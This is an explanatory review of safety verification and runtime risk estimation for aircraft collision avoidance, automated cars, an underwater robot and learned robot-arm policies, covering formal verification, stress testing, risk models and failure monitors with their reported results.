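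### Neural networks in place of the table

The table for unmanned aircraft takes up over two gigabytes, much more than the one for airliners. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes this as too much for older avionics. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Together they need less than three megabytes. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) reports that, in simulation, networks of this kind performed about as well as the table.

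The saving makes the system harder to check, because an engineer can inspect any entry in a table but cannot test every one of a network's infinitely many possible inputs. Even 1.5 million simulated encounters cannot rule out a wrong answer between the tested points. In *Reluplex* (2017), a team led by Guy Katz tried to prove that properties of the networks hold for every input in a given range.

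Each network has 300 units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Fixing which units are active reduces the network to linear equations, which are easy to solve, but 300 units allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations. The solver, also named Reluplex, first ignores the rule that connects each unit's input to its output. It then repairs violations one at a time and splits the problem into cases only when repeated repairs fail. The user specifies an unwanted output, and the solver looks for an input that produces it. If it can show that no such input exists, the network has the desired property.

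The team tested ten properties. For 42 networks, the solver proved two properties stating that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead in specified conditions. It proved four others for one network each, including that the network advises "strong right" when an intruder is close on the left. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. The solver proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours but ran out of time on the remaining four. It also ran out of time checking whether one network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

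Two properties were false. In one network, the solver found an input for which the advisory was inconsistent with the original table, and the team planned to retrain that network. The other property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated option for a distant, slow intruder, and it failed in 35 of 36 networks. The team decided that this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, and left them unchanged.

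The solver used rounded arithmetic for speed, so the team could not fully guarantee its proofs. The solver could prove that small input changes never alter the output much, but only around selected points or for small networks.

More importantly, each property concerns one output at one moment, whereas a collision results from a series of advisories and movements. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argues that a proof of safety must include the motion of the aircraft. The paper uses simplified open-source systems because some versions of ACAS X were not public. In 2020, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* noted that nobody had proved the 45 networks prevent every collision.

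*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from an existing proof that any controller whose advisories stay within certain limits is safe for an unlimited time, then checks whether a neural network stays within those limits. The check found unsafe outputs in networks that issue vertical advisories. In one case, a network advised the pilot to climb and then to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more.

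### Certification in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have accepted ACAS Xa, the table-based system for airliners, but airlines have not started using it. The US standards body RTCA adopted it in 2018, after developers had flown 279 scripted encounters in two test campaigns and a nine-month trial in ordinary operations had shown that it needed further adjustments. European rules recognised the system only from March 2025, and until then Boeing and Airbus would not install it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), no ACAS Xa was in operation by January 2026, and no US rule required airlines to switch to it. The standard for helicopters was still a draft. The Federal Aviation Administration stopped certifying new TCAS models in 2022, but manufacturers can keep producing existing ones indefinitely.

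Neural networks are further from approval. Katz and colleagues consider the acceptance of an optimised table a significant step, but they expect systems containing neural networks to need new regulatory processes. These would consider both the network and the wider system around it.

### Searching for likely failures

Random simulation shows how often a system fails but reveals little about how, because failures are rare. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. At every step of a simulated encounter, a learning program acting as an adversary chooses the random events, which here are the manoeuvres pilots make when not following an advisory. The program receives a reward for causing a near collision, a penalty proportional to the distance by which the aircraft miss each other, and a further penalty for every unlikely event.

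The penalties are logarithms of probabilities, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A failure that needs one 1-in-100 event therefore scores better than one that needs three independent 1-in-10 events, which have a joint probability of 1 in 1,000. Without the penalties, the adversary would find absurd failures, such as a pilot repeatedly swerving towards the other aircraft.

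The researchers received ACAS X from the FAA as a finished program and could not read its internal state, so they controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. By replaying the same seeds, the adversary can recreate an encounter up to any chosen moment and then try a different continuation.

An adversarial search for failures in a development version of ACAS Xa found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. These are not failure rates, because the encounters started from dangerous positions and the adversary made 1,000 or 2,000 attempts to cause a near collision in each. An unsuccessful search also does not prove that an encounter is safe.

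In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, and the pilot then began to climb from below the intruder. Fast turns made this worse by shortening the time available. Other failures began when a pilot manoeuvred hard in the wrong direction before following the advisory, or suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely. The researchers considered these cases extremely unlikely. Earlier advisories could prevent some of them, but would also cause more needless alerts.

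The three-aircraft search found a problem in the coordination messages, which aircraft exchange in pairs. If one aircraft receives both "do not climb" and "do not descend", it stays level while the others go around it. In some encounters all three received contradictory messages, so all three followed the same vertical rate and flew towards each other. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

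A further search, starting from 2,700 encounters, found only 10 in which ACAS X failed but TCAS did not. This suggests that ACAS X has few weaknesses that TCAS lacks, at least under the test conditions. Those conditions were favourable because the simulated sensors had no noise and every pilot obeyed each advisory after a fixed delay.

### Where the model no longer fits

The table's variables do not include the type of intruder, so an airliner and an aerobatic aircraft with the same position and speed lead to the same advisory. Yet the aerobatic aircraft may turn or dive in ways that are rare in the radar records. The early ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, because Kochenderfer and colleagues had not explicitly included such approaches in the optimisation model. That omission caused unnecessary alerts, but leaving out a dangerous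 manoeuvre could make alerts come too late.

TCAS and ACAS Xa give no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, the radio device that answers signals from other aircraft, unless that aircraft broadcasts its position in another way. Even then, ACAS Xa can issue only a traffic advisory. Many gliders and ultralights have no transponder. The versions of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft can also use radar or cameras, but the errors of these sensors are harder to model.

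Pilots do not always follow TCAS advisories. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, while the second followed TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that the collision would not have happened if TCAS had detected that the first crew was descending and advised the second to climb. Engineers later changed the TCAS rules to cover this situation. ACAS X is designed to treat the pilot's response as uncertain, and procedures now give its advisories priority over a controller's instructions.

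In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The airliner's TCAS detected the helicopter and issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact. It issued no resolution advisory, because TCAS suppresses these below 900 feet during descent. Designers chose this limit partly because aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger advisories in arriving aircraft. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but the NTSB points out that nobody lowered the limit.

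ACAS Xa has the same limit for resolution advisories as TCAS. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, presented the NTSB with simulations of the accident in which ACAS Xa gave the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier than TCAS. In the simulations, lowering the limit to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. Fitting the helicopter with a development version of ACAS Xr, with the airliner's system unchanged, cut the risk by more than half. The NTSB reviewed a bill that would require the FAA only to study whether lower limits are feasible, and said that this would not fully implement its recommendation.

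For some new kinds of aircraft, such as electric air taxis, engineers lack the radar records to build encounter models and have to rely on expert judgement. Aviation's existing safety record depends heavily on the protections around airliners. In US general aviation, where few aircraft have collision avoidance systems and pilots often rely on seeing each other, Katz and colleagues put the rate of mid-air collisions at about one per four million flight hours, 160 times the rate for jet airliners.

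## A risk model for a simulated car and an underwater vehicle

A precomputed table like the one in ACAS X would be far too large for a car in a town, which also has to cope with pedestrians, rain and dirty cameras. Engineers have therefore looked for coarser measures that a car can calculate as it drives.

### Rules based on distance and speed

Time-to-collision needs only two measurements, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed. But if two cars drive ten metres apart at a steady 20 metres per second, the closing speed is zero and the time-to-collision is infinite, so the measure gives no warning until the car in front brakes.

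Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules expressed as formulas, covers this case. Its rule for following another car gives the distance needed if the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rule assumes that the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only gently:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b is the weakest braking it can be relied on to achieve, and B is the front car's hardest braking. Patel's Kaiserslautern dissertation, *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems*, defended in 2024, uses a response time of 1.4 seconds and values of 2, 3.8 and 9.8 metres per second squared for a, b and B. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, they need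 a gap of 78 metres. If the rear car can also brake at 9.8 metres per second squared, 36 metres is enough.

The required distance therefore depends heavily on values chosen in advance. Schneider and colleagues warn that fixed values can make a car too cautious, since human drivers often break the RSS rules in ordinary traffic, and suggest adjusting the values during operation. They also point out that neither formula accounts for how road users react to one another. The formulas also don't change when mud covers a camera or a radar fails.

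### The bow-tie calculation

In *ReSonAte*, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) tried to include such conditions by turning the bow-tie diagram, a design-time analysis tool, into a calculation that runs while the vehicle moves. The diagram starts with threats, which are ordinary events that could lead to harm, and continues through a loss of control to the harmful consequence. Barriers along the way may stop one event from leading to the next.

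For a simulated car at Vanderbilt University, the threats were a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in the car's path. Loss of control meant approaching either at an unsafe speed, and the consequence was a collision. The first barrier was the neural network that drove the car from camera images and was meant to slow it in time. The second was an automatic emergency brake, which used radar and took over when the car's stopping distance exceeded the distance to the obstacle.

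The expected number of collisions per minute is the threat rate multiplied by the failure probability of each barrier under present conditions:

collision rate = threat rate × P(network fails | conditions) × P(brake fails | conditions)

The conditions include the weather, known faults and the outputs of runtime monitors. If there are several threats, the model adds their contributions. Suppose threats arise 1.5 times a minute, the network fails to slow the car in 10% of cases and the brake fails in 20%. The collision rate is then 1.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.03 a minute, or one collision in about 33 minutes. If dirt on a camera raises the network's failure probability to 40%, the rate rises to 0.12 a minute.

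This is a hazard rate, so the exponential formula converts it into a probability of collision. Designers can set a maximum acceptable rate and have the car stop when the estimate exceeds it.

### When barriers fail together

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if a failure of the first barrier does not make the second more likely to fail. If the brake fails every time the network does, the collision rate in the example is 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 per minute, five times the original estimate.

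*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example of such a dependence. A car detects that its steering control has failed and brakes to a stop as a fallback. But if the road is slippery, braking is impaired too, and the car may still collide.

A model can account for such a shared cause by including it among the conditions. In the next example, also invented, the road is wet a fifth of the time and threats again arise 1.5 times a minute.

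| Road | Share of time | Network fails | Brake fails | Collisions a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 80% | 5% | 10% | 0.0075 |
| Wet | 20% | 30% | 60% | 0.27 |

On average, the network still fails in 10% of cases and the brake in 20%, so multiplying the averages again gives 0.03. The correct average is 0.8 × 0.0075 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.06, twice as high. A model that ignores whether the road is wet also gives wet and dry minutes the same risk, although a wet minute is 36 times as dangerous.

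ReSonAte can make this distinction because its failure probabilities depend on current conditions. However, this protects only against shared causes that the designers listed and the car can detect. Otherwise, Hartsell and colleagues assume that the barriers share no causes of failure and that the success of one does not affect another. This assumption was partly justified for their car because one barrier used cameras and the other used radar, although rain can impair both.

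Their way of measuring the second barrier also helps. They count how often a loss of control leads to a collision, so the network has already failed in every case they count. The resulting probability includes, on average, any tendency of the brake to fail in the same situations as the network. This does not help when two barriers come before the loss of control, because the method measures each of those in isolation.

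### Fitting the failure probabilities

Hartsell and colleagues used 300 simulations in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to measure how well the network avoided other vehicles. In each run, another vehicle obstructed the car once, no pedestrians crossed, and other conditions varied. A run counted as a failure if the car approached the other vehicle at an unsafe speed. The network seemed about as good at detecting pedestrians as vehicles, so the researchers used the same probabilities for both threats.

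These probabilities depended on seven inputs. Six were yes-or-no outputs from detectors that checked each of three cameras for blur and for an obstructed view. The seventh was a score for how different the current images were from the network's training images. The six detectors alone allow 64 combinations, which would leave fewer than five runs for each. The researchers therefore estimated each input's effect separately and combined them with a formula that treats the inputs as independent.

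Suppose the network succeeds in 90% of all cases, but in only 80% of those with a blurred left camera and 80% of those with a blurred right one. When both cameras are blurred, the formula gives a success probability of 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.9, or about 71%. If the network can compensate for one blurred camera but not for two, the true probability could be far lower. This shortcut made 300 runs sufficient, but it can underestimate the risk of some combinations.

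The emergency brake's probability of success fell as rain increased, because rain added noise to the simulated radar. It fell to zero if the radar failed.

### Predicted and observed collisions

The researchers then tested the estimates in 46 scenes with random amounts of cloud, rain and standing water. They also added blur, obstructions and excessive brightness to the camera images. They had used a few of their 46 generated scenes to fit the model, so the fitting and test data probably overlapped.

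The test recorded the number of collisions in each of 608 simulated runs. The average was 0.829 collisions a minute, or about 500 in total. At that rate, a one-minute run has a 56% chance of at least one collision. Such frequent collisions made the agent's risk much easier to measure.

Hartsell and colleagues compared their changing estimate with a fixed rate of 0.829 for every run. They scored both by log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to all the observed outcomes together, where a value closer to zero is better. The changing estimate did better, scoring −709.8 against −740.7 for the fixed rate. The fixed rate had an advantage in this comparison because it was calculated from the same outcomes it was used to predict. A rate chosen beforehand would have scored worse.

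The difference of 30.9 is strong evidence that the estimate contains useful information about individual runs, but the improvement per outcome is modest. Over the 608 outcomes, the fixed rate assigned a geometric mean probability of about 29.6% to the number of collisions that occurred, and the changing estimate assigned about 31.1%. Much of the variation was still due to chance, as expected from a model that estimates a rate and not the exact number of crashes.

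In a separate comparison of six scenes with 20 runs each, collisions became more frequent as the weather and faults got worse, and the estimated rates rose too. Across the full set of outcomes, predicted and observed rates agreed fairly well up to one predicted collision a minute, but above that the estimates tended to be too high. Hartsell and colleagues do not explain why. Several detectors may have responded to the same problem, so that the formula counted its effect more than once.

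This error would matter little for deciding when to stop, because any sensible limit would be far below one collision a minute. The calibration of the estimates at the very low rates people would accept on a road matters more, but 608 runs are too few to establish it.

The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its inputs needed far more time and memory. Adding them increased the average cycle time of the driving software from 24 to 217 milliseconds and its use of graphics memory from 47% to 87%. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about three metres in 217 milliseconds. The researchers also averaged the last 20 risk estimates to smooth fluctuations. At that cycle time, the average would cover more than four seconds, so it would take time to fully reflect a sudden danger.

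### The underwater trial

To test the method on a vehicle with different hazards, Hartsell and colleagues also applied it to a simulated underwater robot, the BlueROV2. The robot had to follow a pipeline and avoid stationary obstacles such as rocks and plants. An obstacle closer than 30 metres counted as a threat, and one closer than 5 metres as a loss of control. The researchers fitted the probabilities to 350 simulations with different obstacle sizes, starting distances and thruster faults.

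In the trial Hartsell and colleagues report, one of the robot's six thrusters dropped to 60% efficiency after 45 seconds, and the estimated probability of collision rose to 0.25. The control software then redistributed the work among the thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the trial does not show whether the estimates match how often such runs would end in a collision. They call the results preliminary and say they were still checking the estimates in more simulations.

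### What made the estimates possible

Hartsell and colleagues report that the car drove a fixed route in a fixed town, but they do not discuss how the estimates might change elsewhere. Their experiments therefore test how the estimates respond to weather and camera faults, but not to unfamiliar junctions or new kinds of road user.

Only three weather variables changed, and Hartsell and colleagues explicitly assume that the model is given the exact environmental conditions. A real car has to infer these conditions from sensors that may be wrong. The researchers list uncertainty about the current state as future work.

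They also explicitly assume that the barriers are independent and acknowledge that a bow-tie diagram cannot represent complex interactions between events. They consider the simple chain sufficient for many common hazards, including those in their two examples.

Their systems were prototypes that crashed relatively often, so ordinary random sampling produced enough failures. They expect a refined system to fail mainly under rare combinations of bad conditions and faults, and propose directing future simulations towards these combinations.

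This is necessary because their fitting method can overestimate the probability of rare failures. The method divides the number of failures plus one by the number of runs plus two, which avoids an estimate of zero when a small sample contains no failures. But if a barrier fails once in 10,000 cases, 300 runs will usually contain no failure, and the estimate will be 1/302, about 33 times too high. Validation would also need far more runs, like the millions that Uesato and colleagues used to check their estimates.

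A later Vanderbilt dissertation, *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, makes runtime risk assessment part of a larger framework. One component detects when the assumptions behind a neural network's training no longer hold, and another selects a response to the estimated risk. The dissertation demonstrates the framework on a small remote-controlled car and in CARLA.

### Bayesian networks

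A Bayesian network can represent shared causes directly. If a variable for a slippery road is linked to both steering and braking, the network raises both failure probabilities when the road is slippery. SINADRA, which Reich and Trapp introduced in 2020, uses a Bayesian network mainly to predict what other road users will do.

SINADRA can indicate risk earlier than time-to-collision because it uses the situation to predict what other vehicles will do. For example, a car approaching a red light is likely to brake even though its speed has not yet changed. SINADRA first identifies the type of situation, then estimates the probabilities of different intentions, such as braking or driving on. It uses these to predict a range of possible paths and calculates the risk from them. *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment* demonstrates the software in CARLA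 by estimating the risk that the vehicle ahead will brake. Fraunhofer researchers have also applied causal Bayesian networks in a project with Hitachi on mobile robots that share warehouses with workers.

The right probabilities are hard to find. *Don't Get Yourself into Trouble! Risk-aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) uses a Bayesian network to estimate the risk of collisions with pedestrians from the number of people nearby, the time and the weather. The researchers knew of no published crash data to build an accurate network from, so they chose the probabilities arbitrarily. A network like this can be used to show that the software works, but not to estimate how often real collisions happen.

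In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) linked this kind of model to the operational design domain. Their example was a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians. They started from the hazard of the car failing to detect a pedestrian and worked back to conditions that could contribute to it, such as fog, poor light and speed. They then defined measurable ranges for each condition, such as five levels of fog based on visibility in metres.

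The Bayesian network combines the current conditions with three other kinds of evidence: how well the training data cover relevant scenes, how uncertain the detector is about its output, and how much testing it has passed. The result is a degree of confidence in the detector, not a collision rate. Experts set most of the initial probabilities, which simulations can later refine. When a hazard requires several events at once, the method multiplies their probabilities, so shared causes need the same care as in the bow-tie calculation.

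Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also used simulated runs to learn where to set the domain's boundaries. Under one learned rule, when the sun is low, the car is inside its domain if its lights are dim and outside it if they are brighter. This rule is hard to explain physically and may be an accident of the simulated runs. They demonstrated the complete method in CARLA with changing weather, but did not compare its confidence scores with how often the detector missed a pedestrian.

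### A learned indicator and its labels

In *LADRI*, Patel and Liggesmeyer (2024) trained a neural network to rate risk from a car's own sensors. They contrast this approach with SINADRA's Bayesian network. LADRI rates how severe the possible harm is and how hard the situation is to control. They tested it on two faults in simulated highway driving: unintended acceleration behind another car at 60 kilometres per hour, and braking for no reason with a vehicle behind. They conclude that LADRI responded accurately to changing situations, but they do not compare its ratings with crash frequencies.

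Patel developed the method further in his dissertation and compared four types of learned model. The best two matched the correct severity label in 99.92% of cases and the correct controllability label in 99.89%. The neural network matched them in only 91% and 87% of cases.

These percentages measure agreement with a formula. Patel created the labels by applying thresholds to time-to-collision, the distance required by RSS, and the braking needed to avoid the car ahead. He included the same three quantities among the models' inputs, so the models mainly had to learn his thresholds. Feth and colleagues had given their network the harder task of inferring its formula-based label from camera images.

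The labels are also questionable. The dissertation's table counts a longer RSS distance as safer, but the RSS distance is the gap a car needs, not the gap it has. Applied as printed, the formulas give the lowest severity to two cars driving ten metres apart at a steady 20 metres per second, because they need 78 metres. They give the highest severity to two cars moving at one metre per second, because those cars need only about five metres. A model can therefore agree almost perfectly with these labels and still predict danger poorly.

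Patel trained the models on a simulated winding road and tested them on a straight one, with unintended acceleration, emergency braking by the car ahead, and vehicles moving into or out of the lane. He acknowledges that a model that works in one highway scenario may need significant adjustment for another, and that rare situations provide little training data. In the emergency-braking scenario, rain reduced the road's friction coefficient to 0.3, which limits braking to about 2.9 metres per second squared. The dissertation lists a fixed minimum braking rate of 3.8 metres per second squared for the formula that produced the labels, so the labels for that scenario assumed stronger braking than the wet road allowed.

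## Failure monitors for robot arms when the scene changes

Hartsell and colleagues could list the conditions that caused their simulated car to crash, such as rain and blurred cameras, but nobody can do this for a robot arm in people's homes, where the objects, light and tasks differ from one kitchen to the next. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes robots moving gradually from factory assembly lines into such spaces.

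Most policies for these arms are trained by imitation learning. People steer a robot through a task many times, and a neural network learns to reproduce the movements from the camera images. A vision-language-action model (VLA) also takes a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate". The network usually outputs a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk. The arm carries out some of them, and the network predicts a new chunk from new images. A small error can move the arm into a position that no demonstration covered, where further errors become more likely.

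A failure monitor estimates at runtime whether the robot will fail to finish its task. This differs from estimating the risk of harm, because a robot can fail harmlessly by leaving a block beside its box, or knock over a glass and still succeed in delivering the bowl. None of the monitors in this section estimates severity.

### Two warning signs

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that needs no examples of failure. Staging failures can damage the robot, and no set of examples would cover every way a task can go wrong.

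FIPER's first score compares the outputs of two small neural networks to measure how unfamiliar the current observation is. The first network has fixed random weights, so its output for a given observation is arbitrary but always the same. Römer and colleagues trained the second to reproduce that output on observations from successful runs. The second network does this well for similar observations and badly for very different ones, so the gap between the two outputs indicates unfamiliarity. Both networks take the policy's internal summary of the images as input, so a change that the policy ignores should have little effect on the score.

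The second score measures the policy's uncertainty over actions. These policies draw each action chunk at random from a learned distribution, so one image can lead to different plans. FIPER draws many plans for the same image and measures how scattered they are. Variance would be misleading here. If half of the plans take the hand 10 centimetres to the left of an obstacle and half take it 10 centimetres to the right, the variance is 100 square centimetres, although every plan is sensible. If the plans were spread evenly between those two positions, the variance would be only about 33, although many would hit the obstacle.

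FIPER therefore sorts the planned positions into bins and computes their entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of plans in each bin. With logarithms to base 2, two equally full bins give an entropy of 1 and eight give 3. The score is the sum of the entropies for all steps of the chunk.

FIPER sums each of its two scores over a short recent window, so that a single odd image does not trigger an alarm. It raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds, because a new object in the background may not disturb the policy, and a moment of indecision may pass.

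### A threshold from successful runs

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a chosen false-alarm rate, without assuming any particular shape for the scores' distribution. Suppose engineers record 99 successful runs, note the highest score in each, and want false alarms on at most 5% of successful runs. They sort the 99 values and use the 95th smallest as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. Only the top five places are above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%.

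With n successful calibration runs and a target rate α, the threshold is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 10% target therefore needs at least nine successful runs, and a 5% target at least 19. The guarantee holds on average across possible sets of calibration runs. For any one set of 99 runs and a 5% target, the true rate typically differs from the target by about two percentage points.

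The method does not limit missed failures. A monitor that produced random numbers would also meet the 5% target but catch only about 5% of failures. The guarantee requires new runs to resemble the old ones. If someone dims the lights, all the scores may rise, and successful runs may set off the alarm far more than 5% of the time.

FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds. This rule suits this method well because false alarms cannot be more frequent than with either score alone.

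### FIPER's results

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, with some runs in altered scenes. They used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. Their main measure, balanced accuracy, averages the share of failures that set off an alarm and the share of successes that did not, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would score 0.5.

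| Task | What they altered | Balanced accuracy | Average time of correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks into boxes (simulated) | Block sizes, box positions | 0.66 | 32% of the time limit |
| Stacking three blocks (simulated) | Block sizes, target position | 0.73 | 28% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | Its shape and size | 0.71 | 32% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | Its starting shape and twist | 0.85 | 33% |
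| Pushing a chair into place (real) | Its starting position | 0.96 | 27% |

FIPER averaged 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the best of four existing methods. It caught about 91% of failures, but it also raised an alarm on 35% of successful runs. If it had raised an alarm whenever either score exceeded its threshold, it would have caught every failure but also raised an alarm on 95% of successful runs.

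The guarantee does not cover the threshold used for these results. This threshold has a separate cut-off for each moment of the run, and exceeding any one of them raises an alarm. If the scores at 20 moments were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Successive scores are closely related, so the real probability is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

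With a threshold designed to cover whole runs, FIPER caught 72% of failures and raised false alarms on 16% of successes. Correct alarms came later, at 47% of the time limit instead of 30%. False alarms were still almost three times as common as the average target rate of 5.5%. One likely reason is that the tests included successes in altered scenes, which the guarantee does not cover. Römer and colleagues also used the same successful runs to train the unfamiliarity score and set the thresholds, which they acknowledge is not strictly valid. A network's errors tend to be smaller on its own training data, so the threshold may have been too low.

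Balanced accuracy gives full credit to an alarm in the last second of a failed run. Römer and colleagues therefore propose a time-weighted version:

score = ½ × (average credit for failures + share of successes without an alarm)

An alarm a tenth of the way through a failed run receives a credit of 0.9, an alarm at the end receives almost none, and a missed failure receives 0. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, as does one that raises an alarm at the start of every run, so a useful monitor must score above 0.5. FIPER scored 0.65.

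### Unfamiliar or dangerous

Researchers often test robot policies on LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO are altered versions of it, and VLAs succeed far less often under their changes to cameras, lighting and objects. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) recorded how often SmolVLA, a small VLA, failed under each of the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus.

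| What changed | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| Lighting | 14% |
| Background texture | 17% |
| Sensor noise | 23% |
| Layout of the objects | 34% |
| Starting position of the robot | 35% |
| Camera viewpoint | 55% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81% |

The tests used levels 1 and 2 for most kinds of change but levels 4 and 5 for object layout, so the changes were not equally strong. The table therefore shows results only for this policy in these tests, and a stronger change in lighting might have hurt performance more.

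The results show that unfamiliar input is not the same as dangerous input. The policy failed in 13% of runs when nothing had changed. A new background raised that rate by only four percentage points, even though it alters much of the image. Rewording the instruction left the starting scene unchanged but made the policy fail six times as often.

A monitor that measures only how unfamiliar an observation is can raise many needless alarms. One method that Römer and colleagues compared with FIPER measures how far an observation lies from those in successful runs, and it raised an alarm in 76% of the runs that succeeded.

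Unfamiliarity can still be a useful signal. Jadhav and colleagues used AUROC, a standard measure on which guessing scores 0.5, to compare how well monitors rank failed runs above successful runs of the same task. On ten tasks in one kitchen, a score based only on unfamiliarity reached 0.805, while a monitor trained on both successes and failures reached 0.698. On ten longer tasks, the trained monitor did better, scoring 0.707 against 0.663 for unfamiliarity.

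### Monitors in altered scenes

A monitor can be trained to check a policy's internal activity for signs of failure. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter VLA, in simulation with a black rectangle covering part of its input images. Its successes fell from 57 in 100 runs to 17. They recorded the activity of one layer at every step and fitted a weighted sum of these values to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

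Within failed runs, this score had an AUROC of 0.972 for separating the last 15 steps before the failure from other steps. A score based on how much the policy's actions varied under small changes to the image did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.496. Mahato and Ren then applied the first score, without refitting it, to runs in which they shifted the camera image, and its AUROC dropped to 0.689.

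Even the higher figure is little evidence of how the monitor would perform in new situations, because the fitting and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The steps before a failure also tend to come late in a run, so the score may partly measure how far the task has progressed. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise frequent false alarms. The threshold was set so that about 5% of steps in runs with unaltered images would exceed it. Because each run has hundreds of steps, this produced 3.32 separate warnings per run. Some of these may have been justified, since the policy often failed with unaltered images too. In another test, a shift in the colours caused no failures in 100 runs, so the test could not show whether the monitor detects failures. The absence of failures is puzzling, because the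 policy failed in 43 of 100 runs with the original colours.

If a monitor works poorly in altered scenes, engineers can include such scenes in its training and calibration. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this for SAFE, an earlier monitor that uses a small network trained on the policy's internal activity. They added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions, then tested the monitor in LIBERO-Plus and on a real arm, with clutter, different lighting, new objects and new tasks.

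They report F1, which combines the share of alarms that precede a failure (precision) with the share of failures that set off an alarm (recall). F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is low if either is low. The last column shows the F1 of a monitor that raises an alarm on every run.

| Policy and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
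| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings. For π0 on the real arm, however, raising an alarm on every run would have given an F1 score of 0.73, much higher than either monitor's. This is partly because F1 ignores successful runs that raise no alarm. The 0.73 implies that 58% of runs fail, so constant alarms have a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 1. The monitors' scores are also averages over nine alarm levels, some of which may suit this policy badly.

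Rajaprakash and colleagues also report a figure they call ROC-AUC, which rose from 0.59 to 0.80 for OpenVLA. It is not comparable with the 0.972 above because they calculated it from the same nine alarm levels and list a value of 0 for constant alarms, which would normally score 0.5. They add that the monitor may still do badly under changes unlike those in its training, and that the extra runs do not restore the conformal guarantee.

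### Predicting the result of an action

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, trained a monitor with two parts. One rates the risk visible in the current image. The other takes the action chunk that the policy proposes, predicts a compressed representation of the resulting scene, and rates its risk. Both parts learn from successful and failed runs. In a failed run, the training target rises steadily from 0 to 1 because nobody has marked when things began to go wrong.

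ReAP raises an alarm if either part exceeds its threshold, whereas FIPER requires both. In one test with OpenVLA, where each part had a false-alarm target of 15%, ReAP's rule caught 62 of 75 failures and raised false alarms on 21 of 75 successes. Requiring both parts would have caught 41 failures with six false alarms. Because either part can trigger ReAP's alarm, their false-alarm rates can add up to 30%, and the observed rate was 28%.

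ReAP does not read the policy's internal activity, so engineers can apply it to a different policy. Liu and colleagues trained it on runs of one policy, tested it on another, and measured the results with the time-weighted score.

| Policy tested | Trained on the same policy | Trained on the other policy |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.780 | 0.746 |
| OpenVLA | 0.701 | 0.629 |

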